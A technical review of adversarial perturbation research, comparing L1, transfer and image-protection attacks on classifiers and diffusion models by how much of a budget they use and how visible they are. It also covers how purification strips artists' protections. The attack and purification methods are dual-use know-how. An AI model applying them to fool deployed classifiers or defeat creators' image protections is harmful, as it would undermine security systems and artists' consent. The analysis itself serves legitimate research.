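Some of these attacks fit inside a standard L-infinity budget while using very little of it. On the CIFAR-10 WideResNet, L1-APGD fooled the model on 93.0% of images with a cap of 8 levels, compared with 96.9% without a cap. An L1 budget of 4 can saturate at most 127 coordinates at that cap, so u is at most 0.042 and PSNR is at least 43.9 dB. On the ImageNet ResNet-50, the success rate was 85.0% with a cap of 4 levels, where u is at most 0.0085 and PSNR is at least 56.8 dB. AutoAttack's ImageNet perturbations at the same L-infinity budget had a u of about 0.57.

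### The same total, spread more widely

A capped attack might look less concentrated only because it makes a smaller total change. To rule this out, Shirian and colleagues measured the L1 norm of each successful capped perturbation and reran the uncapped attack on the same image with that norm as its budget. The table gives medians.

| Images | Attack | Largest change, no cap (levels) | Largest change, capped | Effective support, no cap | Effective support, capped |
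|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L1-APGD | 78 | 16 | 37 | 90 |
| CIFAR-10 | SLIDE | 73 | 32 | 38 | 55 |
| ImageNet | L1-APGD | 117 | 4 | 215 | 1,770 |
| ImageNet | SLIDE | 39 | 8 | 502 | 981 |

The uncapped reruns succeeded on at least 97% of these images, so both patterns usually work at the same L1 norm. At equal L1 norm, PSNR rises by 10 log10 of the ratio of effective supports, which is roughly 9 dB for L1-APGD on ImageNet and 4 dB on CIFAR-10.

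Much of the rise in effective support follows from arithmetic. With a total of L and a cap of c, effective support is at least L/c, which is 1,275 for a total of 20 and a cap of 4 levels (4/255). The cap forces the attack to spread its changes, and the experiment shows that the attack still works when they are spread out.

The capped perturbations are still sparse. An ImageNet photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 coordinates, so an effective support of 1,770 is about 1.2%. In the median L1-APGD example, the top 5% of coordinates hold nearly all of the change, with or without a cap. Sparsity is hard to avoid when the total change is 20, which equals 5,100 levels in an 8-bit image. Each changed coordinate in a saved image must move by at least one level, so at most 5,100 coordinates, or 3.4%, could change.

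Denser perturbations also fool undefended models, but they can need a larger total change. The tenth-of-a-level changes in Pintor and colleagues' ImageNet test could have an L1 norm of up to 60 at this image size. L1 attacks therefore make very large changes at a few coordinates mostly because doing so minimizes the total change needed to fool the model.

On the ImageNet ResNet-50, the capped images also scored as more similar to the originals. Median LPIPS fell by 68% for L1-APGD, from 0.0155 to 0.0049, by 38% for FMN and by 26% for SLIDE. FMN's uncapped score was 0.0041, lower than L1-APGD's capped score, so the choice of attack mattered about as much as the cap. Shirian and colleagues did not test whether people could see the difference. Across all their successful ImageNet examples, LPIPS tended to rise with the size of the largest change (rank correlation 0.34) and was only weakly related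 to effective support (0.13).

### Why clipping afterwards fails

Clipping the large changes from a finished perturbation is a simpler but very misleading way to test whether an attack needs them. Shirian and colleagues compared both methods on 4,750 CIFAR-10 images with a cap of 16 levels.

| Attack | Success, clipped afterwards | Success, optimised under the cap |
|---|---|---|
| L1-APGD | 46.7% | 92.2% |
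| FMN | 3.8% | 91.9% |

Clipping removes part of the change without moving it to other coordinates, as in the four-number example above. It probably hurts FMN most because FMN's perturbations end at the decision boundary, while some of L1-APGD's go well past it. FMN can do nearly as well without a few large changes, so the 3.8% alone doesn't show that it depends on them.

### When a tighter cap raises success

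On the vision transformer, L1-APGD succeeded on 63.5% of images without a cap and on 78.75% with a cap of 32 levels. Every perturbation within the cap is also allowed without it, so the uncapped search must have missed some successful perturbations.

Running the attack more times per image narrowed a similar gap on ResNet-50. With one run per image, L1-APGD succeeded on 88.7% of 700 images without a cap and 92.7% with a cap of 64 levels. Keeping the highest-loss result of five runs raised these figures to 92.4% and 94.4%. A plausible reason for the gap is that the gradient better predicts the effect of the smaller changes that a cap allows.

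When the uncapped search is weak, caps appear to reduce attack success less than they really do. On the vision transformer, L1-APGD's 67.25% success at a cap of 4 levels is 106% of its uncapped success, but only 85% of its success at 32 levels. The problem is smaller on the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, where the full L1 AutoAttack reached 98.5% on a sample of 1,000 images and L1-APGD alone reached 96.2%. L1-APGD with five restarts and FMN with five times as many steps also kept about 96% of their uncapped success at a cap of 16 levels.

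### Adversarially trained models

The results are much more mixed for models trained to resist attacks. The table again gives the tightest cap, in levels, that kept 95% of the uncapped attack's success rate.

| Norms used in training | Images | L1-APGD | SLIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | CIFAR-10 | 32 | 64 |
| L1, L2 and L-infinity | CIFAR-10 | 64 | 64 |
| L-infinity | CIFAR-10 | no cap | 64 |
| L-infinity | ImageNet | no cap | 4 |

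L1-APGD needed its largest changes against the two models trained on L-infinity attacks, where it lost more than 5% of its success even with a cap of 64 levels. This makes sense if such training mainly makes small changes less effective. Tramèr and Boneh found an extreme case on MNIST, where a network trained with an L-infinity budget of 0.3 had learned to ignore pixel values below roughly that level. Most MNIST pixels are black, so raising one by less than the threshold has no effect, but a larger increase can. Such a simple defence doesn't work on photographs, so this only partly explains the results for the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models.

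SLIDE's cap of 4 levels on ImageNet doesn't fit that explanation. The way SLIDE takes steps may account for some of the difference. At the settings Shirian and colleagues used, one step on a 224 by 224 photograph changes about 1,500 coordinates by less than a level each, so the attack starts with a fairly spread-out pattern. The change in SLIDE's correction method may also have helped the capped runs.

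Against the L1-trained model, uncapped L1-APGD succeeded on just 8.7% of images, so its 32-level result describes only the images that were easiest to attack.

### Where to spend a shared budget

Shirian and Vadaei (2026), in *Don't Waste the Noise*, studied attacks that start with changes spread almost evenly over the image, the other extreme. They allowed an average change of 4 levels per coordinate, which is an L1 norm of about 48 on a CIFAR-10 image, twelve times the total in the first study. They also capped the change to each pixel at about 12 levels, with some random variation, so using the whole budget would require changing at least roughly a third of the coordinates.

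Their method first computes the gradient of the true label's score on the original image. From the gradient's size at each pixel, it makes an importance map M, scaled to average 1. The attack then maximises

loss + λ × average of (Mᵢ − 1)|δᵢ| / b

where b is the allowed average change and λ sets the strength of the guidance. A change at a pixel with above-average importance earns a reward, and a change at a less important pixel incurs a penalty. The limits stay the same, so the attack can still change any pixel.

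The experiments compared the guided attack with two versions of APGD and a related attack called PMA on ten models built to resist attacks, all under the same limits. The guided attack beat the best of the three on every model, by 2.5 to 17.7 percentage points, without a larger total change. The unguided attacks put about 11% of their change in the most important 10% of pixels, close to the 10% that an even spread would give. Guidance raised that share to between 19% and 30%.

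Shirian and Vadaei then replaced the map to see where the gain came from. These are success rates on one model per dataset.

| Importance map | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.2% | 23.9% | 24.0% |
| Randomly shuffled | 14.2% | 28.2% | 29.2% |
| Reversed | 14.5% | 25.9% | 23.4% |
| From the gradient | 19.6% | 37.9% | 36.8% |

Even a shuffled map helped, although it contained no information about which pixels mattered. A likely reason is that the penalty shrinks changes wherever the loss gradient is too weak to offset it, which leaves budget for more useful coordinates. The correct map added another 5 to 10 points.

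On CIFAR-10, the success rate peaked at 20.6% with λ at 0.35 and fell to 14.7% with λ at 1, even though the share of change in the most important pixels kept growing. Which pixels matter can shift as the image changes, so a perturbation heavily concentrated in the pixels that mattered originally can miss the ones that matter later.

The gains are also measured against attacks that use an L1 budget poorly. L1-APGD, adapted to the same limits, succeeded more often than the guided attack on all three models where Shirian and Vadaei compared them, with rates of 32.6% versus 18.0% on CIFAR-10 and 69.0% versus 36.0% on ImageNet. Choosing coordinates well clearly helps against resistant models, but it helps this much because both studies fix the L1 total.

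The guided attack succeeded more often but distorted images more visibly by every measure reported. On CIFAR-10, the average largest change rose from 11.5 levels with the cross-entropy version of APGD to 16.8 with the guided attack, and SSIM fell from 0.981 to 0.955. On ImageNet, LPIPS rose from 0.042 to 0.051.

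## Transfer attacks: when saturation becomes visible

A transfer attack needs neither the target model's gradient, which PGD uses, nor its scores, which GreedyPixel uses. The attacker builds the perturbation on a surrogate model and sends the perturbed image to the target, hoping that both models make the same mistake. Without feedback from the target, the attacker can't tell when the perturbation is large enough, so most papers use a large budget, typically 16/255. At that budget, a fully saturated perturbation gives a PSNR of 24.0 dB.

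Minimum-norm attacks transfer poorly because they stop as soon as the surrogate model misclassifies the input. *TREND* (2020) reports that examples from DeepFool and from Carlini and Wagner's attack transferred less readily than those from PGD. Raising the margin κ improved transfer for Carlini and Wagner's attack, but it also increased the L2 and L-infinity norms of the perturbations.

### Why momentum could raise saturation

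Iterated sign attacks can also overfit the surrogate. In *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) made examples on Inception-v3 with a budget of 16 levels and tested them on Inception-v4. FGSM fooled Inception-v4 on 28.2% of images. Taking ten smaller sign steps fooled Inception-v3 every time but Inception-v4 only 22.8% of the time. Adding momentum raised the iterated attack's success on Inception-v4 to 48.8%.

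Their attack, MI-FGSM, keeps a running total of gradients and takes the sign of that total:

g = μ · (previous g) + (current gradient) / (its L1 norm)

Transfer was best with μ near 1, the value that weights all past gradients equally. Suppose a coordinate's gradients over four steps are 5, −2, −1 and 3. A plain sign attack moves it up, down, down and up, so it ends where it began. MI-FGSM with μ = 1 follows the sign of the running total, which is 5, 3, 2 and then 5, so it moves the coordinate up four times.

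With ten steps of ε/10, a coordinate reaches the limit only if all ten steps move it in the same direction. If gradients are equal in size and each independently has an 80% chance of being positive, 11% of coordinates reach the limit without momentum and 60% with it. At a 50% chance, the shares are 0.2% and 25%. Real gradients are neither equal nor independent, so these figures show only that momentum increases the share, not by how much.

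Dong and colleagues found that successive perturbations were more alike with momentum (MI-FGSM), and suggested that the larger L2 norm this produces may help transfer. They didn't count saturated coordinates, so the rise in saturation is an inference. The larger norm can't fully explain the better transfer, because FGSM saturates nearly every coordinate and transfers much less well than MI-FGSM.

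Other transfer attacks average the gradient over several altered copies of the image. This could also make the gradient's signs change less between steps, because components specific to one copy partly cancel.

*Making Adversarial Examples More Transferable and Indistinguishable* (Zou, Duan and colleagues, 2020) comes closest to measuring the share of saturated coordinates. Its baseline attack combined momentum, random resizing and blurred gradients, and changed each coordinate by an average of 10.46 levels out of 16, so at most 65% of coordinates can have been saturated. Replacing the sign with tanh, a function that flattens large values but keeps small ones small, and momentum with Adam, a standard optimiser, cut the average change by about a quarter, to 7.86 levels, which caps saturation at 49%. Success against six defended models still rose from 82.0% to 83.1%, so the baseline's extra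 change was unnecessary.

### Twenty-three attacks at one budget

*Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared 23 transfer attacks with PGD on 5,000 ImageNet photographs, usually with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. With a budget of 16/255, every attack had a lower PSNR and a higher LPIPS than PGD. Only two versions of an attack called RFA had a better SSIM than PGD.

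The table shows five of the attacks at two budgets. Success is the average over four undefended targets, and u comes from the PSNR formula.

| Attack | ε (levels) | Success | PSNR (dB) | u | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 8 | 36.3% | 33.7 | 0.44 | 0.866 | 0.058 |
| PGD | 16 | 54.3% | 28.1 | 0.39 | 0.714 | 0.175 |
| MI-FGSM | 8 | 46.0% | 32.1 | 0.62 | 0.816 | 0.104 |
| MI-FGSM | 16 | 62.8% | 24.9 | 0.83 | 0.576 | 0.290 |
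| DI | 8 | 62.8% | 33.4 | 0.46 | 0.864 | 0.062 |
| DI | 16 | 76.2% | 28.0 | 0.40 | 0.713 | 0.176 |
| RFA | 8 | 23.1% | 30.4 | 0.92 | 0.884 | 0.074 |
| RFA | 16 | 75.2% | 24.5 | 0.89 | 0.751 | 0.226 |
| GAP | 8 | 34.2% | 30.2 | 0.98 | 0.769 | 0.125 |
| GAP | 16 | 67.4% | 25.2 | 0.77 | 0.611 | 0.285 |

Momentum more than doubled u at 16/255, as the toy model would suggest. DI, which here averaged over five randomly resized and padded copies of the image per step, used almost exactly as much of the budget as PGD. It succeeded far more often than PGD, so its advantage must come from the direction in which each coordinate moves.

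GAP instead reaches the limit through clipping. Its generator's output has no size limit until a final step clips it to ±ε. At a budget of 8, a saved image with a u of 0.98 must have at least about 90% of its coordinates at the limit, because the next largest possible change is 7 levels. That estimate may be a little high, because Zhao and colleagues define PSNR with each image's own brightest value instead of 255, which understates PSNR for photographs without pure white. If the true PSNR were 0.2 dB higher, the minimum would still be about 70%.

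Saturation does not necessarily damage the picture. RFA uses most of its budget but has the best SSIM of all the attacks. Its surrogate is an adversarially trained network, and Zhao and colleagues suggest that the resulting perturbations are smooth and leave the image's structure mostly intact.

They also asked ten graduate students to pick the image with higher visual quality in each of 3,000 pairs of adversarial images at 16/255, and the generators' images did worst.

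### Equal success instead of equal ε

The benchmark compares attacks at the same ε, so a stronger attack gets no credit for needing less. Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization*, argue that this creates the apparent conflict between transfer and image quality. They ran attacks at budgets from 2 to 32 levels and compared their quality at equal success rates. To reach about 50%, MI-FGSM needed a budget of 22 levels. MDCSMEF, a newer attack that averages gradients at points around the current image, needed 6. Full saturation at those budgets gives 21.3 and 32.6 dB. (Dong and colleagues had made the same point in 2017, noting that momentum could reach a required success rate with a smaller perturbation.)

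The reported success rates are averages over eight models, including the surrogate. If PGD always fools the surrogate, its reported 32% at 16/255 corresponds to about 22% on the seven real targets. Including the surrogate raises the success rates of weak attacks more than those of strong ones, so it doesn't create the reported advantage.

Zhao and colleagues' own results provide an independent check, which DI easily passes. At a budget of 8, DI had a higher average success rate than PGD at 16, and a higher rate on three of the four targets, with an LPIPS of 0.062 against PGD's 0.175. MI-FGSM has a smaller advantage. Its success rate at a budget of 8 is about halfway between PGD's two success rates. Linear interpolation between PGD's LPIPS scores gives about 0.12 at that success rate, compared with 0.104 for MI-FGSM.

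GAP fails the check. It was stronger than PGD at 16/255, but at 8/255 it succeeded slightly less often and had more than twice the LPIPS. PGD might lose that lead at higher success rates, where it would need a budget above 16/255. Dai and colleagues didn't test generators like GAP, so their conclusion holds for several iterative attacks but not for transfer attacks in general.

I think this answers half of the benchmark's criticism, by showing that better transfer does not have to mean a worse-looking image. The other half, that a shared ε is a poor guide to visibility, still stands, and it seems stronger given that one attack has a budget of 22 and another has 6.

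Comparing attacks at equal success also requires that success depend on ε. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), a study of medical-imaging models, found that success barely changed with ε. For budgets from 2 to 32 levels, average black-box success stayed between 75.5% and 79.0% on convolutional networks and between 91.4% and 92.8% on vision transformers. On such models, an attacker who uses 16 levels by habit degrades the image more than a smaller budget would, with almost no gain in success.

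### Penalising the largest change

Dai and colleagues also propose a modification, called ST, that works with many existing attacks. It changes the objective to

maximise loss − λ × (largest absolute change), with every change still between −ε and +ε

The maximum is awkward to optimise directly, as Carlini and Wagner found with their L-infinity attack. ST uses the fact that λ times the largest change equals the highest value of v·δ over all vectors v whose L1 norm is at most λ. It then updates δ and v in turn:

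1. Add α(u − v) to δ, where u here is the original attack's direction and α is the step length. Clip the result to the budget and the pixel range.
2. Add β(2δ_new − δ_old) to v. If its L1 norm now exceeds λ, shrink every entry towards zero by the same amount until it equals λ.

For example, if α = β = 1, λ = 6 and the budget is 16, δ might start at (12, 8, 3, 1) and v at zero, with u fixed at (5, 2, 1, −1). The first step changes δ to (16, 10, 4, 0), after clipping 17 to 16. The second step gives (20, 12, 5, −1), and shrinking each entry toward zero by up to 14 makes the new v (6, 0, 0, 0). On the next round, v lowers the first coordinate of δ from 16 to 15, while the others move to 12, 5 and −1. The original attack would have left the first coordinate at 16.

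Dai and colleagues added ST to seven attacks and ran them for ten steps at 16/255. Each cell gives the result before and after adding ST. The last column gives NIQE, which measures how unnatural an image looks without comparing it with the original. A lower score means the image looks more natural.

| Attack | Success (%) | PSNR (dB) | LPIPS | NIQE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 32.0 → 32.3 | 28.6 → 30.6 | 0.155 → 0.128 | 8.3 → 6.7 |
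| MI-FGSM | 42.9 → 44.2 | 26.9 → 29.5 | 0.289 → 0.198 | 13.1 → 10.4 |
| MDCSMI | 46.7 → 46.9 | 25.6 → 26.3 | 0.343 → 0.317 | 23.7 → 19.9 |
| DIM | 57.1 → 57.2 | 26.9 → 29.1 | 0.296 → 0.220 | 10.3 → 9.0 |
| GRA | 74.7 → 75.2 | 26.6 → 27.8 | 0.262 → 0.213 | 7.9 → 7.4 |
| MDCSMEF | 81.2 → 83.0 | 28.1 → 28.6 | 0.214 → 0.199 | 7.1 → 6.7 |
| OPS | 96.1 → 95.7 | 26.2 → 27.0 | 0.293 → 0.257 | 6.8 → 5.8 |

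LPIPS fell by 17% on average and NIQE by 14%, while PSNR rose by 1.4 dB. These gains are probably a little overstated, because Dai and colleagues chose λ separately for each attack on the same 1,000 images they used to report the results.

Lowering ε would also improve image quality, but the attack would succeed less often. To match the 2.6 dB improvement that ST gave MI-FGSM, an attacker using the same share of the budget would have to cut ε from 16 to about 12. ST improved quality while slightly raising the success rate. Across the full range of budgets, MI-FGSM with ST produced better image quality than MI-FGSM alone at equal success rates.

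Choosing a better attack matters much more than adding the penalty. At about 50% success, ST reduced MI-FGSM's budget from 22 levels to 20, whereas switching to MDCSMEF reduced it to 6. With a vision transformer as the surrogate and success near 63%, OPS with ST had an LPIPS of 0.042, compared with 0.156 for the best of three attacks designed to be hard to see. Much of that gap may come from OPS itself, since ST reduced LPIPS by only 7% on average with this surrogate.

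### Does the penalty reduce saturation?

Dai and colleagues suggest that ST reduces the number of saturated coordinates, but they offer this only as a plausible explanation and don't count those coordinates. Their PSNR figures are consistent with the explanation. For MI-FGSM, u fell from about 0.52 to 0.29 with ST. The share of saturated coordinates can't exceed u, so it was at most about 52% without ST and 29% with it. The share probably fell, although these figures are only upper limits.

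The objective gives little reason to expect a fall. If the loss is linear and the largest change is t, every useful coordinate should also move by t, because this raises the loss without adding to the penalty. The best t is then ε if the gradient's L1 norm exceeds λ, and zero otherwise.

A more general argument covers curved losses. Dai and colleagues report that with ST the largest change usually still equals ε, so the penalty is at its maximum, λε. Any allowed perturbation with a higher loss would have the same penalty or a lower one, so it would be a better solution. An exact solution that reaches ε must therefore also maximize the loss without the penalty.

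The improvement must therefore come largely from the path that ST takes in ten steps. In the four-coordinate example, v pulls the largest change back for a few rounds. If the attack continued, however, every coordinate would eventually reach the limit, because the entries of u have a total size of 9 and λ is only 6. Counting saturated coordinates after 10, 50 and 200 steps would be a good test of this explanation.

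Dropping the sign function may also contribute. For MI-FGSM, λ was 2.4 times the number of coordinates. If u contained only +1 and −1, its L1 norm would be too small to overcome that penalty, and the perturbation would stay near zero. The published settings make sense only if u has larger entries, so u is probably the momentum before the sign function is applied. Coordinates with small gradients would then move less, much as they do under Zou and colleagues' tanh.

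The comparison with other penalties used MI-FGSM at 16/255.

| Penalty | Success | PSNR (dB) | LPIPS | NIQE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.86% | 26.92 | 0.289 | 13.08 |
| Largest change | 44.19% | 29.48 | 0.198 | 10.36 |
| L2 norm | 44.58% | 28.35 | 0.258 | 9.52 |
| L1 norm | 42.44% | 28.70 | 0.241 | 7.68 |

In Dai and colleagues' results, the L2 penalty had 0.39 points higher success than the penalty on the largest change, although they write that the latter had the highest success. All three penalties improved every quality score shown here, and the L1 penalty had by far the best NIQE. They don't report tuning λ separately for the L1 and L2 penalties, so the comparison is weak evidence that the largest change is the right thing to penalise.

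### What viewers notice

Dai and colleagues did not test their images on people, and the scores they used are imperfect substitutes for human judgment. Lp norms are the least reliable of these scores. An appliedAI blog article cites work showing that images a small Lp distance apart can look very different and images a large distance apart can look alike.

To test LPIPS on ordinary distortions, its designers showed people an original image and two distorted versions and asked which version was closer to the original. LPIPS agreed with their choices more often than SSIM or L2 distance did. But LPIPS relies on a neural network, which an adversarial image can fool.

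appliedAI made PGD examples against VGG-16, an image classifier, then added the same perturbations to other photographs. VGG-16 misclassified 99% of the first group and 7% of the second. When LPIPS, a measure of perceptual distance, also used VGG-16, it scored the first group as further from the originals. The gap between the two sets of scores fell from 0.181 to 0.005 when LPIPS used AlexNet, an older network, instead.

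Dai and colleagues used the AlexNet version of LPIPS, and transfer attacks are designed to fool networks they weren't built on. A strong transfer attack could therefore raise the LPIPS score without making the image look any worse. In Zhao and colleagues' results, DI transferred far better than PGD with almost the same LPIPS, so the effect is probably small for DI, though it could be larger for other attacks.

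Texture also affects what people notice. SSIM partly accounts for this because it penalises the same noise more in smooth areas than in busy ones, but in the GreedyPixel study it still ranked some attacks differently than viewers did. Zhao and colleagues showed viewers versions of only ten photographs and didn't break down the results by texture, so the results don't show how much texture hides a saturated perturbation.

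LPIPS is also a poor way to compare an attack with an ordinary edit, such as a small crop. It compares features at matching positions, so it penalises a crop for shifting the picture, even though a viewer without the original would see nothing wrong. That viewer might well notice an attack's coloured speckle in a clear sky.

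## Image protection tools: different patterns under one budget

Some artists and photographers add protective adversarial perturbations to their pictures before posting them, so that anyone who uses an AI image generator to edit a picture or imitate its style gets a spoiled result. Like a transfer attacker, the owner doesn't know in advance which model will process the picture, but the owner has more reason to care how the altered picture looks.

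### What each tool disrupts

Most of these tools target latent diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion. In these models, an encoder compresses the picture into a smaller array of numbers, called the latent. A second network, the denoiser, removes noise from the latent step by step, guided by a text prompt, and a decoder turns the result back into a picture.

PhotoGuard, from MIT, has two attacks. The simpler one targets the latent, as MIT EECS's *Using AI to protect against AI image manipulation* explains. Kim, Nam and colleagues (2025), in *BlurGuard*, write its objective as

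minimise ‖E(x + δ) − z‖², with every change between −ε and +ε

where E is the encoder and z is the latent of some unrelated picture, such as a plain grey one. An editor that starts from the protected picture then works from something closer to grey. PhotoGuard solves this with PGD's sign steps.

AdvDM attacks the denoiser. During training, a denoiser predicts the random noise added to a latent, and its loss is the squared error of that prediction. AdvDM raises the protected picture's average loss over different amounts of noise. It also takes sign steps under an L-infinity budget.

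Glaze tries to prevent style imitation. According to *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (Martin, Chan and Ma, 2025), it generates a copy of the artwork in a different style, then alters the original so that a neural network extracts similar features from both. Glaze limits the perceptual difference from the original, not the change at each coordinate. Nightshade uses a similar method to target concepts. For example, it might alter a picture of a dog so that its features resemble a cat's, and a model trained on enough of these pictures learns the wrong meaning of "dog".

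*DIA* (Hong, Son and colleagues, 2025), short for DDIM Inversion Attack, targets editing methods that rely on DDIM inversion. Several methods run the diffusion process backwards to find the noise that would generate the picture, then generate a new picture from that noise with a different prompt. DIA attacks this whole chain. One version, DIA-PT, maximises the distance between the latent before and after inversion. The other, DIA-R, maximises the difference between the protected picture and the one regenerated after inversion. Both use sign steps.

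### Seven methods at a budget of 0.05

Hong and colleagues ran their two attacks and five earlier methods with a stated budget of 0.05 and measured the average PSNR over 700 pairs of original and protected pictures. The earlier methods included SDS, which is related to AdvDM but takes less compute, and PID, which attacks the encoder.

A budget of 0.05 is ambiguous because its size depends on the range of pixel values. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, it allows a change of 12.75 levels, and full saturation gives a PSNR of 26.0 dB. If they run from −1 to 1, the input range for Stable Diffusion's encoder, it allows 6.4 levels, and full saturation gives 32.0 dB. The table shows u for both scales. The typical change is the root mean square, which doesn't depend on the scale of the budget.

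| Method | Described pattern | PSNR (dB) | Typical change (levels) | u, 0 to 1 | u, −1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PID | low-frequency | 28.4 | 9.6 | 0.57 | 2.29 |
| PhotoGuard | uniform scales | 33.8 | 5.2 | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| SDS | low-frequency | 34.0 | 5.1 | 0.16 | 0.63 |
| AdvDM | low-frequency | 34.7 | 4.7 | 0.13 | 0.54 |
| DIA-PT | low-frequency | 36.5 | 3.8 | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| DIA-R | hard to see | 40.3 | 2.5 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
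| Glaze | hard to see | 41.2 | 2.2 | 0.03 | 0.12 |

(A low-frequency pattern varies slowly across the picture, like a stain, whereas a high-frequency one changes from pixel to pixel, like grain.)

Hong and colleagues do not state which scale the 0.05 budget uses, but PID can't have kept to it on the −1 to 1 scale, because its u would be 2.29, which is impossible. The 0 to 1 scale fits all seven methods, but it gives surprisingly low values for the other six. PhotoGuard would have a u of 0.17 after 60 sign steps, while uniform random noise has 0.33 and PGD on classifiers usually ends well above that. Very short steps could explain the low values. Alternatively, PID may have run on the 0 to 1 scale and most of the others on the −1 to 1 scale, in which case the methods did not share a budget.

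Glaze's u is the hardest to interpret. Hong and colleagues list Glaze among the methods run with PGD at 0.05, but the published tool uses a perceptual limit. If they kept that limit, a u computed from an L-infinity budget would mean little.

These figures can't be used to calculate the saturation share, because PSNR doesn't distinguish a few large changes from many small ones. PhotoGuard's share could be anywhere from zero to about 17% on the 0 to 1 scale, or from zero to about 67% on the other scale. Both upper limits may be somewhat too low, because the PSNRs are averages over pictures.

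### A smaller change can protect better

Hong and colleagues then edited the protected pictures with nine combinations of inversion and editing methods. They measured how much each result's layout differed from the original's (structure distance) and how well the edit preserved the background. Strong protection raises structure distance and LPIPS and lowers the PSNR of the background.

| Method | PSNR before editing (dB) | Structure distance | Background PSNR (dB) | Background LPIPS |
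|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | n/a | 0.025 | 24.4 | 0.091 |
| PID | 28.4 | 0.063 | 20.0 | 0.288 |
| PhotoGuard | 33.8 | 0.077 | 19.7 | 0.262 |
| SDS | 34.0 | 0.069 | 20.6 | 0.270 |
| AdvDM | 34.7 | 0.094 | 19.6 | 0.284 |
| DIA-PT | 36.5 | 0.106 | 18.2 | 0.341 |
| DIA-R | 40.3 | 0.125 | 16.3 | 0.294 |
| Glaze | 41.2 | 0.044 | 21.4 | 0.193 |

PID's mean squared change was about 15 times DIA-R's, yet DIA-R disrupted the edits more on all three measures. Glaze changed pictures about as little as DIA-R and had the weakest effect. Excluding Glaze, structure distance mostly rose as the perturbations got smaller, so using more of the budget didn't give more protection here.

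The tools' objectives explain the results better. Every edit in this test used inversion, the process DIA attacks. *DDIM Inversion as a Perturbation Amplifier* (2026) finds that inversion magnifies protective perturbations into severe distortions, which would help a small perturbation that targets inversion. The test is therefore unfair to Glaze, which is meant to interfere with models that learn an artist's style. PID also did well in the one setting that suited it, plain DDIM inversion followed by plain DDIM generation, where edits of PID-protected pictures matched their prompts less closely than with any other method.

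### Patterns that follow the picture

Software may easily find a perturbation that people can hardly see. Martin and colleagues examined Glaze and Nightshade with LightShed, a network designed to reconstruct the protective perturbation from the protected picture alone. If the reconstruction contains enough information, measured by its entropy, LightShed flags the picture as protected and subtracts the reconstruction from it to remove the perturbation.

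The LightShed paper compares four versions of each of nine pictures, which are the original, one with Glaze, one with Nightshade, and one with Nightshade followed by Glaze. LightShed's internal features grouped the versions mainly by picture. Within each group, the Nightshade versions were separate from the originals, and the versions with both tools overlapped with the Glaze ones. Using both tools made the perturbation easier to detect.

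Martin and colleagues conclude that both tools produce structured perturbations closely tied to the content of the picture. Their evidence varies in quality. We would expect any faint perturbation to produce the grouping by picture, because the four versions look almost the same. In another test, they blacked out one patch of the original at a time and measured the average difference from the protected picture. Blacking out a bright patch creates a large difference whether or not the perturbation depends on the patch's content, so the results mostly show where the picture is bright.

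Their frequency analysis, on a separate set of 42 pictures, is more convincing. Glaze and Nightshade changed the spectrum mainly along the directions where the picture already had strong structure. Random noise would have spread its energy over all directions and stood out most where the picture had little energy of its own.

A high PSNR therefore offers limited protection against detection, because a detector can learn the regularities of a tool's output even if each change is only a couple of levels. But the samples are small and LightShed was built to recognise perturbations of this kind, so the results don't show that every detector would succeed.

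### What survives processing

Websites usually compress and resize protected pictures, and someone who wants to edit a picture may also purify it, or process it to remove the perturbation. Researchers originally used purification to defend classifiers from attackers, but here the attacker uses it. The owner can't adapt the perturbation after publishing the picture.

Hong and colleagues repeated one editing test after processing the pictures in several ways. The table gives structure distance, which was 0.025 for unprotected pictures. JPEG compression discards fine detail, AdverseCleaner filters out fine patterns, and noisy upscaling adds random noise before a generative model redraws the picture. The first column comes from 140 pictures and the others from 700.

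| Method | Unprocessed | JPEG, quality 70 | AdverseCleaner | Noisy upscaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoGuard | 0.081 | 0.042 | 0.060 | 0.038 |
| AdvDM | 0.070 | 0.068 | 0.048 | 0.034 |
| SDS | 0.064 | 0.067 | 0.055 | 0.036 |
| Glaze | 0.042 | 0.030 | 0.034 | 0.035 |
| DIA-PT | 0.104 | 0.046 | 0.039 | 0.037 |
| DIA-R | 0.084 | 0.062 | 0.062 | 0.035 |

JPEG compression removed about 70% of PhotoGuard's effect but only about 10% of AdvDM's. Noisy upscaling left almost no difference between the six methods, although their mean squared changes had differed more than fivefold.

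In *Purify Once, Edit Freely*, Zhao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tested six protections at two budgets on 2,100 tasks in which Stable Diffusion redraws part of a picture. Of the three protections not yet described in this report, Mist attacks both the encoder and the denoiser, while DiffusionGuard and AdvPaint are designed for this kind of editing. EditorClean, the study's own purifier, adds noise and then has a generator with a different architecture redraw the picture. The table gives the PSNR in decibels between edits of the protected picture and edits of the original, so a higher value means weaker protection.

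| Protection | 8/255, unpurified | 8/255, JPEG | 8/255, EditorClean | 16/255, unpurified | 16/255, JPEG | 16/255, EditorClean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvDM | 17.3 | 18.0 | 19.4 | 15.7 | 16.3 | 18.5 |
| SDS | 17.3 | 19.1 | 19.4 | 16.0 | 17.0 | 19.1 |
| PhotoGuard | 16.1 | 18.4 | 19.4 | 14.7 | 16.4 | 17.5 |
| Mist | 16.1 | 18.4 | 19.4 | 14.6 | 16.3 | 17.9 |
| DiffusionGuard | 16.4 | 20.3 | 19.4 | 15.2 | 18.4 | 19.3 |
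| AdvPaint | 15.7 | 19.6 | 19.7 | 13.8 | 16.9 | 19.4 |
| No protection | n/a | 22.2 | 19.6 | n/a | 22.2 | 19.6 |

As the last row shows, purification alters unprotected pictures too, and they reach only 19.6 dB after EditorClean. At 8/255, all six protections end within about 0.2 dB of that figure, so almost none of their effect remains. At 16/255, PhotoGuard and Mist still lower the result by about 2 dB. Some protection therefore survives at the larger budget, but the protected pictures already looked noticeably altered, with an average LPIPS above 0.38.

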